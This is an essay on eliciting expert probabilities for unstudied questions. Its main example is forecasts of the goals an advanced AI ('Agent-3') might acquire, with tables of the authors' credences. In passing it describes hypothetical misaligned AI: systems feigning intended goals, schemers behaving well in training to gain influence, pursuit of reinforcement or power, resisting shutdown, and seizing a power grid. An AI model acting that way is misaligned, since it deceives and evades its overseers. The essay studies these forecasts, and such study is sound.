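# Eliciting expert probabilities on questions that no one has studied

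## What a probability means when no study exists

Expert elicitation is a procedure for getting people who know a subject to express their beliefs as probabilities or ranges. Public agencies and researchers use it when a decision depends on something that nobody has measured. One example is what goals a misaligned advanced AI would have, where "misaligned" means that the system pursues goals its developers did not intend. No one has yet been able to examine such a system, and researchers have no tested theory that predicts a network's goals from a description of its training process. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) called predicting which concepts a network will adopt as goals "more an art than a science (if even that)". He and two colleagues described themselves as extremely uncertain but made themselves write down percentages.

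Those percentages are beliefs, not measured frequencies. No one has trained a thousand such systems and counted how many seek power. No data set, experiment or earlier estimate bears directly on an unstudied question, so beliefs about it differ from other beliefs mainly in how little there is to check them against.

### Checking a stated probability

Some questions already have a recorded answer. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, asked people on his training courses how probable it was that more than 8 million people had described themselves as Muslim in the 2011 census of England and Wales. Anyone can look up the actual figure in the census tables. In another exercise, he asked for probabilities on the number of medals that China would win at the next summer Olympics. He could provide the totals from past Games, but the answer would not exist until the next Games were over.

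Other questions may never get an answer, or may get one too late to be useful. In *Elicited Expert Knowledge*, Booker discusses the risk that nuclear deterrence fails. Nuclear weapons have been used twice, both times in the Second World War, and scholars disagree about how to interpret close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis. Suppose one expert puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year, another puts it at 0.1%, and ten years then pass without nuclear war. The first estimate implied about a 90% chance of such a decade and the second about 99%. The outcome was therefore only 1.1 times as likely under the second estimate, so it is weak evidence about which expert is closer to the truth, even though their estimates differ tenfold.

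The question about AI goals is in much the same position. Even if somebody builds such a system, its behaviour may not settle the question, because a system with unintended goals could have reason to act as though it had the intended ones. People also want the estimate before the system is built. They can check whether an expert's probabilities are consistent with one another, whether the reasons for them are sound, and how well the same expert does on questions with known answers, but none of these checks compares the estimate with the truth.

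### Credence and coherence

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The idea goes back at least to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, as O'Hagan notes, and Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage later developed it. Credence is usually defined in terms of betting. In an example of Booker's, an expert who gives a probability of 0.90 to a terrorist attack on the United States within three months should be willing to pay $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1.00 if the attack occurs. At that credence, the possible gain of $0.10 and the possible loss of $0.90 balance: 0.90 × 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.90 = 0. Someone with a credence of 0.99 would also buy the ticket at that price, so the credence is more precisely the price at which a person is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket.

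Literal bets work poorly for the questions that matter here. Nobody can settle a bet whose outcome never becomes known, and a ticket that pays out after a nuclear war is worth little at any probability. It helps to treat the bet as a thought experiment and replace the money with a jar of 100 marbles, 20 of them red. Suppose a person can choose between two gambles. They win a prize in the first if a judge who knows everything declares the claim true, and in the second if they draw a red marble blindfolded. A person who prefers the first gamble has a credence above 20%. If we then add red marbles until the person no longer prefers either gamble, the share of red marbles is their credence. This method requires only a preference between two gambles, which people can have even when the question will never be settled.

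A credence is personal but not arbitrary. In the lecture slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan, an engineer who has run elicitations on climate and energy since the 1990s, gives two requirements. Credences must obey the laws of probability, and they should converge on the observed frequency where there is plenty of evidence on identical repeated events. An unstudied question has no repeated events, so only the first requirement applies.

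The central rule of coherence is that the probabilities of answers that exclude one another and together cover every possibility must sum to 1. Experts break this rule. Booker describes one who gives an event a probability of 0.05 and later gives 0.90 to its not happening. Suppose the expert sells two tickets at those prices, one that pays $1.00 if the event happens and one that pays $1.00 if it doesn't. The expert collects $0.95 and must pay out $1.00 whatever happens. The rule applies only to answers that exclude one another. Kokotajlo's percentages for an AI's goals may add up to more than 100% without being incoherent, because an AI could have several of the listed goals at once.

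Coherence also constrains answers that a person may never have compared. Someone who gives 30% to a grave nuclear crisis in the next decade, and 10% to nuclear war if such a crisis comes, has committed to at least 3% for nuclear war. If the same person says 1% when asked directly, at least one of the three numbers must change, but the rules of coherence don't determine which. Coherent credences can also be poorly informed, because giving an event a 5% chance of happening and a 95% chance of not happening is as coherent as giving each 50%.

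### Odds and log-odds

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, p / (1 − p). A credence of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With base-10 logarithms, adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by ten.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.00 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 |
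| 10% | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −0.60 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | +0.60 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +0.95 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +2.00 |

(Statisticians often use natural logarithms instead, which multiplies every entry in the last column by about 2.3.)

Percentages make differences near the ends of the scale look small. Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes them. Booker says people find it hard to tell a probability of 0.000001 from one of 0.0000001. For a rare catastrophe, that is a tenfold difference in risk, and it is easier to see in base-10 log-odds, where the two values are −6 and −7. She advises against asking experts for probabilities unless they are used to thinking in them, and lists betting odds among the alternatives.

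Odds also make it easy to see how evidence changes a credence. By Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A credence of 20% is odds of 1:4. A finding four times as likely if the claim is true raises the odds to 1:1, or 50%. A second finding of the same strength, independent of the first, raises them to 4:1, or 80%. In base-10 log-odds, each finding adds 0.60.

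### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such claims turn out to be true. If a person says "70%" about a hundred claims and about seventy turn out to be true, the person is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single forecast of 70% is neither calibrated nor uncalibrated.

When people give intervals for uncertain quantities, the intervals are usually too narrow. O'Hagan reports that when researchers ask for intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time, the intervals may contain it as rarely as 65% of the time. He doubts that overconfidence explains the whole gap, since researchers who pick quantities from almanacs may favour the ones with surprising values. But the pattern also appears in physics, where nobody chose the quantities for their surprising values. Morgan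 shows the recommended values for the speed of light from 1930 onwards, and for more than two decades their stated confidence intervals did not include the value that physicists now accept.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who answers "50%" to every question in a set where half the claims are true is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help you tell which claims are true. A scoring rule penalizes both poor calibration and uninformative answers by giving each forecast a score once the outcome is known. The most common is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the claim is true and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it is false. Scores are averaged over many forecasts, and someone who always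 answers 50% averages 0.25.

Now suppose that a forecaster's credence really is 70%, and that she is wondering whether to report something else. If she reports r, her expected score is

0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)².

The last term is zero at r = 0.7 and positive everywhere else. Her expected penalty is 0.21 if she honestly reports 70%, and 0.25 if she reports either 90% or 50%. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when honest reporting has the best expected score. Some plausible-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, her expected penalty would be 0.7 × (1 − r) + 0.3 × r, or 0.7 − 0.4r. This is lowest at r = 1, so she would do best to report 100% even though she believes 70%.

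All of this requires outcomes. The question about AI goals has no outcome to put into the formula, so an expert loses nothing by exaggerating.

### Where formal elicitation came from

In the early 1950s, logicians and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American military think tank, ran experiments on how well groups of experts predict. Dayé (2018), in *How to train your oracle*, traces the Delphi method to this work. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The experts answered anonymously over several rounds and saw a summary of the group's opinions between rounds. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, observed that answers usually converged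 as the rounds went on. This convergence does not show that the answers were accurate. One later use resembles the question about AI because it concerned what another actor wanted. For the CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives*, in 1970 and 1971, agency employees put numbers on the priority that the Soviet Union would give to upgrading various strategic options five to fifteen years ahead.

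The practice became more formal in nuclear safety, where analysts needed probabilities for reactor risks on which other information was missing or too expensive. Hora and Iman (1989) describe how these were collected for NUREG-1150, a large American reactor study, after critics of earlier work had asked for explicit principles. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still publishes instructions, including Xing and Morrow's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024), for cases where data are sparse or do not apply. In 1995, Morgan and the physicist David Keith published climate experts' probability distributions for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, and a series of similar studies followed. Millner and colleagues explain in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*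 that these studies are attractive because experts can allow for known flaws in climate models that the models' own output cannot reflect. Environmental health researchers adopted the method for policies that Knol and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, say cannot wait for conclusive evidence.

### When it makes sense to ask

In most of these fields, the gap that experts filled lay close to existing measurements or tested theory. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, makes it a condition of elicitation to check first that experts with predictive ability exist, because people can know a great deal about a topic and still have little or no basis for predicting anything about it. As a rough guide, his slides suggest that doubt should grow as questions move from matters of fact that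 depend on empirical science and well-validated models to outcomes that depend on individual and social behaviour. *The seer-sucker theory* assembles evidence that clients who pay economists, stock analysts and political experts for forecasts mostly waste their money.

Questions about the goals of a future AI do poorly on this test. A physical training process would produce those goals, which counts in favour of asking, but no one has a validated model of that process, and what developers choose to train for depends on human behaviour. A strict reader of Morgan could reasonably decline to ask, while a more lenient one could ask and treat the answer as weak evidence, without assuming that specialists will predict better than attentive outsiders.

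His other condition is that elicitation must not become a cheap replacement for research. It is worth doing when even the best available research would leave us knowing too little to make a timely decision. Judging this means comparing how long the decision can wait with how long the research would take. Researchers can already run experiments on the goals that existing networks acquire. If one of those experiments would settle part of the question before the decision is due, asking a panel about that part is a poor use of everyone's time.

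Booker reserves the word "expert" for people whose peers recognise them as knowledgeable in a field and qualified to answer its questions. On an unstudied question, peers can vouch for a person's knowledge but not for their answers. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* uses the word more broadly, for anyone sufficiently familiar with the subject. This usage fits the situation better, because such a person knows related facts and mechanisms. For example, Kokotajlo recounts that researchers trained a tiny network to find a piece of virtual cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay towards the top right. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the network went straight past it to the top right corner. Somebody who knows this result knows that training can instil a goal that merely accompanied the intended one. But the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in a vastly larger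 system trained on different tasks, so the expert has to argue from the maze result to the larger system.

Experts can draw opposite conclusions about a risk from the same facts. Booker points to Waltz and Sagan, two scholars of nuclear deterrence who used the same historical record. Waltz concluded that deterrence works and will continue to work, while Sagan concluded that it is prone to fail. Booker attributes this to wishful thinking, but two people with different views of how states behave could honestly reach these conclusions. In either case, they disagree about what the record implies about the risk, and a probability alone from each of them would not reveal that.

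## Whether to state a rough number

Unstudied questions often come up long before anyone has convened a panel. For example, a colleague might ask how likely future AI systems are to seek power for its own sake. The person asked can give a quick number, use a word such as "unlikely", or decline to answer.

### What words leave open

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase as favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the episode to show the harm that vague language can do.

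Official definitions only partly solve the problem. In the guidelines of the US Director of National Intelligence, "remote" means 1% to 5%, while in those of the National Intelligence Council it covers everything up to 14%. "High confidence" is even harder to interpret. Friedman and colleagues say there is no reliable way to know whether an analyst who uses it means closer to 70% or to 90%. Some analysts use the phrase to describe the quality of their evidence rather than the probability of the claim. In 2017, the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had interfered in the American election to help Donald Trump, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had only "moderate confidence". A reader can't tell whether the NSA thought the claim was less probable or the evidence was weaker.

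This ambiguity does the most harm when a decision depends on a small probability. Suppose two colleagues are deciding whether to fund a $100,000 project to build a safeguard against one type of goal that an AI might acquire. The safeguard will be worth $10 million if AI systems acquire that type of goal and nothing if they don't, so the project is worth funding only if the probability is above 1%. Both colleagues call this outcome "rare", so they seem to agree. But when they write down numbers, one writes 5%, which makes the expected benefit $500,000, and the other writes 0.1%, which makes it $10,000. They disagree about whether to fund the project, and they couldn't have known that from the word "rare" alone.

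The numbers don't have to be accurate to be useful. The colleague who wrote 5% would have to be too high by a factor of five before the project stopped being worthwhile, and the one who wrote 0.1% would have to be too low by a factor of ten before it became worthwhile. If they had written 0.8% and 1.3%, guesses this rough could not have settled whether the project was worthwhile. The colleagues can also ask each other why their estimates differ fiftyfold, and if one of them changes their mind, both can see by how much.

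If the decision on a project depends on whether a probability is above 1%, a person who declines to give a number but still votes has taken a side on that question. It makes more sense to decline when no decision depends on the answer, or when there is time to study the question first.

### Off-the-cuff odds

The AI researcher Nate Soares gave a good example of quick numbers in an essay on how well the long-run future might go. He considered four scenarios, including one where humanity builds a superintelligent AI that does what people would ideally want and another where the AI doesn't. For each scenario, he divided his probability among seven outcomes, from "strong utopia" to "strong dystopia". He called these "ass numbers", meaning that they didn't come from a quantitative model, and warned that they were rough and unstable. He published them anyway because he thought they would tell readers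 somewhat more about his view than words like "likely" would.

I think he is right, mainly because readers can do arithmetic with the numbers. Soares supposes that humanity can never build superintelligence, and gives odds of 4 to 1 that aliens, or an AI that aliens built, would eventually overpower us. He also guesses that a third of technologically advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. Odds of 4 to 1 are 80%, and a third of 80% is about 27%. He later gives probabilities of 50% for defeat by aliens, 30% for defeat by misaligned alien AI and 20% for humans keeping control. These guesses fit together fairly well, and readers couldn't have checked that if he had written "probably" and "quite a few".

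Soares gives odds of 1 to 3 or 1 to 2 (25% or 33%) that many advanced alien species are sentient, provided that his models contain no huge mistakes. He puts the chance of huge mistakes at about one in four, and isn't sure what he would believe in that case. His overall credence could therefore be as low as 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19%, and as high as 0.75 × 0.33 + 0.25, or about 50%. Quoting only the 25% or 33% would make his view look much more definite than it is.

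The blogger Scott Alexander is a well-known defender of such numbers. In *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, Alexander (2013) starts from his own weights, by which living in North Korea is 37% as good as living in the First World. He doesn't believe they are objectively correct, but he finds them interesting. He then turns to a class on Bayes' theorem in which the teacher simply assumed a monthly probability of 5% to work through an example.

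Even an invented number can help when it is used with Bayes' theorem. Suppose a test for hidden goals flags 90% of the AI systems that have one and 10% of those that don't. Someone who guesses that 2% of systems have hidden goals starts from odds of 1 to 49. A flag is nine times as likely if the system has a hidden goal, so a flag raises the odds to 9 to 49, or about 16%. With a starting guess of 5%, the answer is about 32%. Both guesses are made up, but anyone who accepts a figure in that region should conclude that the flag is probably a false alarm, which is easy to miss without a starting number.

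### How much accuracy rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues tested whether the detail in a numerical forecast carries information. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts, all as percentages, on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

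The researchers divided the probability scale into equal bins, moved every forecast to the midpoint of its bin, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. With two bins, every forecast below 50% became 25% and every forecast above 50% became 75%, which imitates an analyst who writes only "we judge that" something will or won't happen. Three bins imitate low, moderate and high confidence, and seven imitate a scale of words from "remote" to "almost certain". The table gives the average increase in the Brier score. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers in each year.

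| Forecasters | Two bins | Three bins | Seven bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| All forecasters | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% |

The figures for superforecasters are large partly because their original scores were so low. A forecast of 2% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004, and rounding it to 25% raises the score to 0.0625. A few questions also pull the averages up. On the median question, rounding worsened superforecasters' scores by 142% with two bins and 10% with seven.

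For forecasters as a whole, rounding to two or three categories loses a lot of accuracy, but rounding to seven loses little. The study therefore supports exact percentages less strongly than people sometimes think. However, rounding to the midpoint assumes that the reader knows exactly which range a word covers. Kennedy didn't know that, and the study doesn't measure the effect of such misreadings.

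Discomfort with numbers is an old excuse for using words instead. In 1964, Sherman Kent of the CIA divided intelligence analysts into "mathematicians" and "poets" according to how comfortable they were with numbers. Friedman and colleagues found no sign that precision helps only the mathematicians. After controlling for accuracy, they found that neither education nor numeracy predicted how finely a person could usefully divide the probability scale. An hour of training in probabilistic reasoning did predict it, as did the number of questions a person had answered, though the latter may be partly because accuracy lost to rounding is easier to detect in a larger set of forecasts.

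These results apply only partly to unstudied questions. The forecasters predicted an average of 76 days before a question closed, and the organisers accepted only questions whose outcomes judges could record. Forecasters could therefore see how their earlier predictions had turned out, which nobody can do with predictions about the goals of a superintelligent AI. The results were also mixed near the ends of the probability scale, where many unstudied risks fall. For forecasts of 14% or less, rounding to seven bins made the average score for all forecasters 3.4% worse but the median score 0.5% better. Under a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved the median score by 7.5%.

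Both colleagues' numbers, 5% and 0.1%, fall in that lowest bin. The study gives little reason to think that ordinary forecasters can tell such probabilities apart. Writing the numbers down is still worthwhile, if only because it shows the colleagues that they disagree.

### False precision and displaced reasoning

The most common objection to rough numbers is that they look more exact than they are. Friedman and colleagues quote Mark Lowenthal, who asks in an intelligence textbook what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Barbara Mellers, one of those colleagues, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that false precision can be a real concern, but that coarse categories throw away the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters. Her reply works for forecasters with a record of accuracy, but it is less convincing for an unstudied question, where we don't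 know who the most accurate forecasters are.

Alexander gives a more general reply in a later essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He considers a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process with two outcomes arbitrarily named heads and tails. The probability of heads is 50% in all three cases, although we know far more about the fair coin than about the unknown process. A probability expresses how likely an outcome is, not how much the speaker knows, so anyone who wants to know that has to ask. Alexander is right about the mathematics, but many listeners don't know to ask. Speakers can help them by giving a range, such as "somewhere between 1% and 15%".

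A weak guess can also displace better reasoning. *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities* (Michael Aird, posting as MichaelA, 2020) discusses the true story of a fire lieutenant whose crew was fighting what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. He became uneasy and ordered everyone out, and the living-room floor collapsed as they were leaving. The fire was in the basement below. He could not explain the order at first, but under questioning he recalled that the room had been too hot and too quiet. If he had instead scored the heat at 0.6 and the flimsiness of the building at 0.5, and multiplied them to get a 30% chance of collapse, he would have left out the quiet, because he didn't consciously know that it mattered.

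The lieutenant could trust his intuition because he had years of practice with fires, where feedback comes quickly and patterns are stable. No one has had such practice with the goals of superintelligent AI, so gut feelings about them don't have the same advantage over an explicit number. MichaelA thinks explicit models may often do better in such conditions.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) worries that a number can distract people from the more important question. (P(doom) is slang for a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) In a story he retells, planners at a mainframe manufacturer carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped them much. But the planners' mistake was choosing the wrong question,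 and answering it in words, such as "demand will probably be high", would have helped them no more than the number did. Harford is more persuasive when he points out that people also make forecasts to get attention or build a reputation, and that a forecast of human extinction can do both with no risk that anyone will later score it.

Publishing a number creates a further problem, because people repeat it without its caveats. MichaelA cites Jason Schukraft, a researcher who decided not to publish numerical estimates of how likely various invertebrates are to be sentient. Schukraft feared that the numbers would "steal the show" from the rest of the work and that readers would anchor on them. MichaelA thinks this objection has substantial merit against publishing numbers, but much less against using them in one's own thinking.

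### Hubinger's "more than 10%"

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, where he works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. His colleague Jacob Coxon had just resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Financial Express reported in *'AI could kill all humans'* that the figure was his own and not Anthropic's, and that he considered the risk from current models low.

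Other writers changed the claim as they passed it on. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) left "more than" out of its headline. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) turned the figure into a "non-zero chance", which would be just as true of a one-in-a-billion risk. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted Hubinger correctly but then moved his deadline from 2036 to 2030. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, this slip more than doubled the yearly risk, from about 1% (10% over ten years) to about 2.6% (10% over four years).

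Many critics objected to the number itself. Shendruk called it "a hunch with a percent sign", and Xataka's *Están jugando con nuestras vidas* dismissed it as meaningless because it could just as well be 90% or 0%. The article is right that "more than 10%" includes 90%, and readers would have learned more from a range. But the estimate excludes 0%, and it shows that Hubinger doesn't regard extinction as a remote possibility, though not whether he has good grounds for that belief.

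*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that when an alignment lead gives a percentage, the public takes it as an expert estimate based on evidence. Gold says epidemiologists during Covid could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, while nobody has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. He accepts that probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but wants people in the industry to describe the dangers in public without a number. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that talk of extinction odds draws attention away from dangers that are easier to think through, such as a rogue AI that seizes a regional power grid and locks out its operators.

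Gold's advice has a drawback, because a reader who hears only that AI "poses serious risks" can't tell whether the speaker means 0.1% or 50%. Numbers also let readers see who disagrees with Hubinger. Harford mentions a project in which AI forecasters put the chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. Killing everyone by 2036 would be one way of killing a billion people by 2050, so it can't be more probable. Yet Hubinger's lowest figure is more than twice the forecasters' highest, so at least one of them must be wrong.

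A reasonable compromise is to use quick numbers freely among colleagues, who can ask how they were reached, and to use them in public only with a caveat in the same sentence. Scribner quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who put the risk at 10% to 20% and gave a caveat short enough to be quoted with the number, that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

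### What to attach to a quick estimate

A rough number is more useful if the expert also states how long they spent on it, what they based it on, and how far another hour of thought might move it, rather than just calling it "a wild guess." For example, an expert might write, "My estimate is about 5%. I spent ten minutes on it and argued mostly from the maze experiment. Another hour could move it as low as 2% or as high as 14%." A reader who thinks we can learn little about superintelligence from a tiny network in a maze would then know to give the estimate little weight. Soares came close to this standard. He said that his numbers came from no model and that he hadn't reflected much on many of them, but he didn't say how far more thought might move them.

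Someone who expects further thought to raise their estimate should raise it now. Their possible later estimates, weighted by probability, must therefore average to the present one. In the example, the person's estimate is 5%, so they must think a fall to 2% is three times as likely as a rise to 14%, because 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 14% = 5%.

The two colleagues can also use this to decide whether to think longer. The $100,000 project is worth funding at either 2% or 14%, so an hour's thought that could lead only to one of those numbers would not change their decision. Suppose their estimate is 1.5%, with a 75% chance that an hour's thought lowers it to 0.5% and a 25% chance that it raises it to 4.5%. If they decide now, they fund the project for an expected gain of $50,000. If they think first, they drop the project at 0.5% and fund it at 4.5%, where the expected gain is $350,000. Thinking first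 therefore has an expected gain of a quarter of $350,000, or $87,500, so the hour is worth $37,500 to them.

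## Defining the question and its possible answers

The colleague who wrote 5% and the one who wrote 0.1% may not disagree. The first might have pictured any AI system that sometimes gathers more resources than its task needs, and the second a system that pursues power above everything else. Their numbers are comparable only if they answered the same question.

### From a topic to a question

No one can give a probability for "What goals will AIs have?" until someone specifies which AIs, in what conditions, at what time, and what would count as a yes. Kokotajlo's forecast, written to accompany *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, narrows the topic to one hypothetical system from that scenario, "Agent-3". Agent-3 reads text and images and operates computers, much as AI agents did in late 2024. It also passes long lists of numbers that humans can't read to its future self and to other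 copies. Its developers put about 95% of their research effort into making it more capable. A small part of its training rewards it for following a written document, the "Spec", and other AI systems do most of the grading. It can do a human research engineer's work ten times faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies of it, is racing its rivals, and will be satisfied unless it finds conclusive evidence of misalignment.

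The credences are conditional on all of these details. Someone who thinks developers could catch bad goals early by reading an AI's reasoning should give different numbers for a system that reasons in plain English. The credences are also conditional on somebody building Agent-3. A person who thinks there is a 20% chance of that, and a 50% chance of a certain goal if it happens, gives only a 10% chance that a system like Agent-3 will exist and have that goal.

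The question also needs a date, because goals can change during training. Kokotajlo sketches a story in which early training gives the system roughly the character its developers wanted, and long practice on autonomous tasks then distorts that character. The forecast describes Agent-3 as already at work inside the company but doesn't specify when to judge its goals, so the date could be the day the company starts using it.

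It is harder to define what counts as a yes. An AI's "goals" could be the ones its internal reasoning refers to, the ones it tells people about, or the ones that best describe its behaviour. Kokotajlo distinguishes these meanings and chooses the last, but he then asks whether a goal will "feature prominently", which experts could interpret differently. In one of his examples, an AI pursues reinforcement in 95% of circumstances and follows the Spec in the other 5%, where the Spec is explicit. One expert could say that the Spec features prominently because the AI obeys it whenever it is clear, while another could say that it doesn't because the AI follows it in only 5% of circumstances. They would give very different credences even though they expect the same behaviour.

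A sharper version might read: "In its first month of internal use, Agent-3 will follow the Spec in at least a quarter of the decisions where some other action would earn it more reinforcement." No one can count those decisions today, but the all-knowing judge from the marble gamble could answer this version without first asking what the author meant, which the judge would have to do for the original.

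### The guesses in the AI Goals Forecast

Kokotajlo divides the possible goals into six categories, the last of which is a catch-all. He adds two kinds of compromise. In an if-else compromise, the AI pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in others, as in the 95% example. In a weighted compromise, it balances two goals all the time, like a person who gives 10% of their income to charity and spends the rest on their family. He and his co-authors Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each gave a credence that each row would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's goals. They also asked three language models but did not take their answers seriously. Their table did not include the row of sums.

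| Category | What it covers | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified goals | What the Spec says, even where the developers meant something else | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Intended goals | What the developers meant, even where the Spec says something else | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of the above | Only some parts of the Spec or the intentions, or a convenient reading of them | 70% | 40% | 50% |
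| Reinforcement | Scoring highly on whatever training rewards | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and instrumentally convergent goals | Things that went along with reward in training, or that help with almost any goal, such as power and knowledge | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | Everything else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| *Sum of the six* | | *260%* | *250%* | *250%* |
| If-else compromises | | 80% | 90% | 80% |
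| Weighted compromises | | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The first two rows are easy to misread. If the developers write a good Spec and Agent-3 follows it exactly as they hoped, that counts only as "specified goals". "Intended goals" is for an AI that follows its developers' intentions when they conflict with the Spec's text. Larsen gives 5% to the first and 30% to the second, so he thinks the more surprising kind of obedience is more likely. A reader who skipped the definitions might mistake his 30% for the chance that the AI does what its developers want.

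Measured by the ratio of their odds, the three differ most over reinforcement, where Kokotajlo's odds are 1 to 1 and Larsen's are 1 to 19. The argument for a high number is that an AI which aims at anything other than reinforcement will sometimes score lower in training, and that training will then change it until it aims at reinforcement. Kokotajlo lists several replies. The AI may score lower too rarely for this to matter in a finite amount of training. Most people aren't obsessed with their own reward signals, though heroin addicts come close. And a competent safety team could set traps that offer the AI a large reward for something plainly against the Spec. The table doesn't show which of these replies persuaded Larsen, so a reader can't tell what would bring the two men closer to agreement.

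An online version of the list, *What goals will AIs have?*, suggests a possible "champion" for each of several hypotheses. It lists Kokotajlo, with a question mark, for the unintended version and Lifland for intended goals. Each gave his category a higher credence than his two co-authors did.

### Why the guesses are not shares

Because the categories can overlap, the sum of each column is the expected number of categories that apply. Kokotajlo expects 2.6 of the six to feature prominently, and the other two expect 2.5. Dividing each column by its sum would make it add up to 100%, but the results wouldn't be the probabilities of each category being the main one. For example, Kokotajlo's 50% for reinforcement would become 50 / 260, or 19%, which isn't an estimate of how likely reinforcement is to be Agent-3's main goal.

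Suppose two forecasters both give exactly the numbers in Kokotajlo's column. The first thinks that whenever reinforcement features at all, it outweighs everything else, so the probability that it is the main goal is 50%. The second thinks it is only ever a side interest, so that probability is zero, but rescaling gives 19% for both forecasters.

The column also doesn't show how often the categories occur together. Kokotajlo gives 50% to reinforcement and 50% to proxies, so the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 50%, if they always occur together, to 100%, if they never do. Anyone designing a safeguard that works against both would want to know where in that range it falls. When two probabilities add up to more than 100%, there must be some overlap. Larsen gives 90% to each kind of compromise, so he must give at least 80% to both together (0.9 + 0.9 − 1). Kokotajlo gives them 80%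 and 40%, so his minimum is only 20%.

Getting credences that must sum to 100% requires a different question, one with exactly one true answer. An example is "Consider the decisions in the first month of use where the six categories imply different actions. Which category correctly predicts the largest number of Agent-3's choices? Divide 100% among the six, and if two tie, count the one higher on the list." Asking what fraction of those decisions each category will govern also gives answers that sum to 100%, but they are estimates of a quantity, not probabilities.

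Suppose an expert is certain that Agent-3 will be the AI in the 95% example, and that the 5% of cases where the Spec wins are enough to make it prominent. The same belief gives these answers:

| Question | Reinforcement | Specified goals |
|---|---|---|
| Will it feature prominently? | 100% | 100% |
| Is it the main goal? | 100% | 0% |
| What fraction of decisions does it govern? | 95% | 5% |

The best wording depends on the purpose. A question about the main goal leaves out minor goals, and a minor goal could still do a great deal of harm if it determines what the system does in the one situation where humans try to shut it down. Allowing the answers to overlap, as Kokotajlo did, means that such goals are counted too.

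### Other ways to divide the subject

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) divides roughly the same possibilities differently. Training strengthens whatever patterns in a network lead to rewarded behaviour, so a motivation gains influence over the AI if acting on it tends to increase that influence. Three kinds of motivation are especially good at gaining influence. "Fitness-seekers" want reward itself, or something closely tied to gaining influence. "Schemers" want something that influence would later help them get, such as a great many paperclips, so they behave well in training to gain that influence. A "kludge" is a mixture of narrower motivations that together earn as much reward as possible. The article gives no probabilities for the three kinds.

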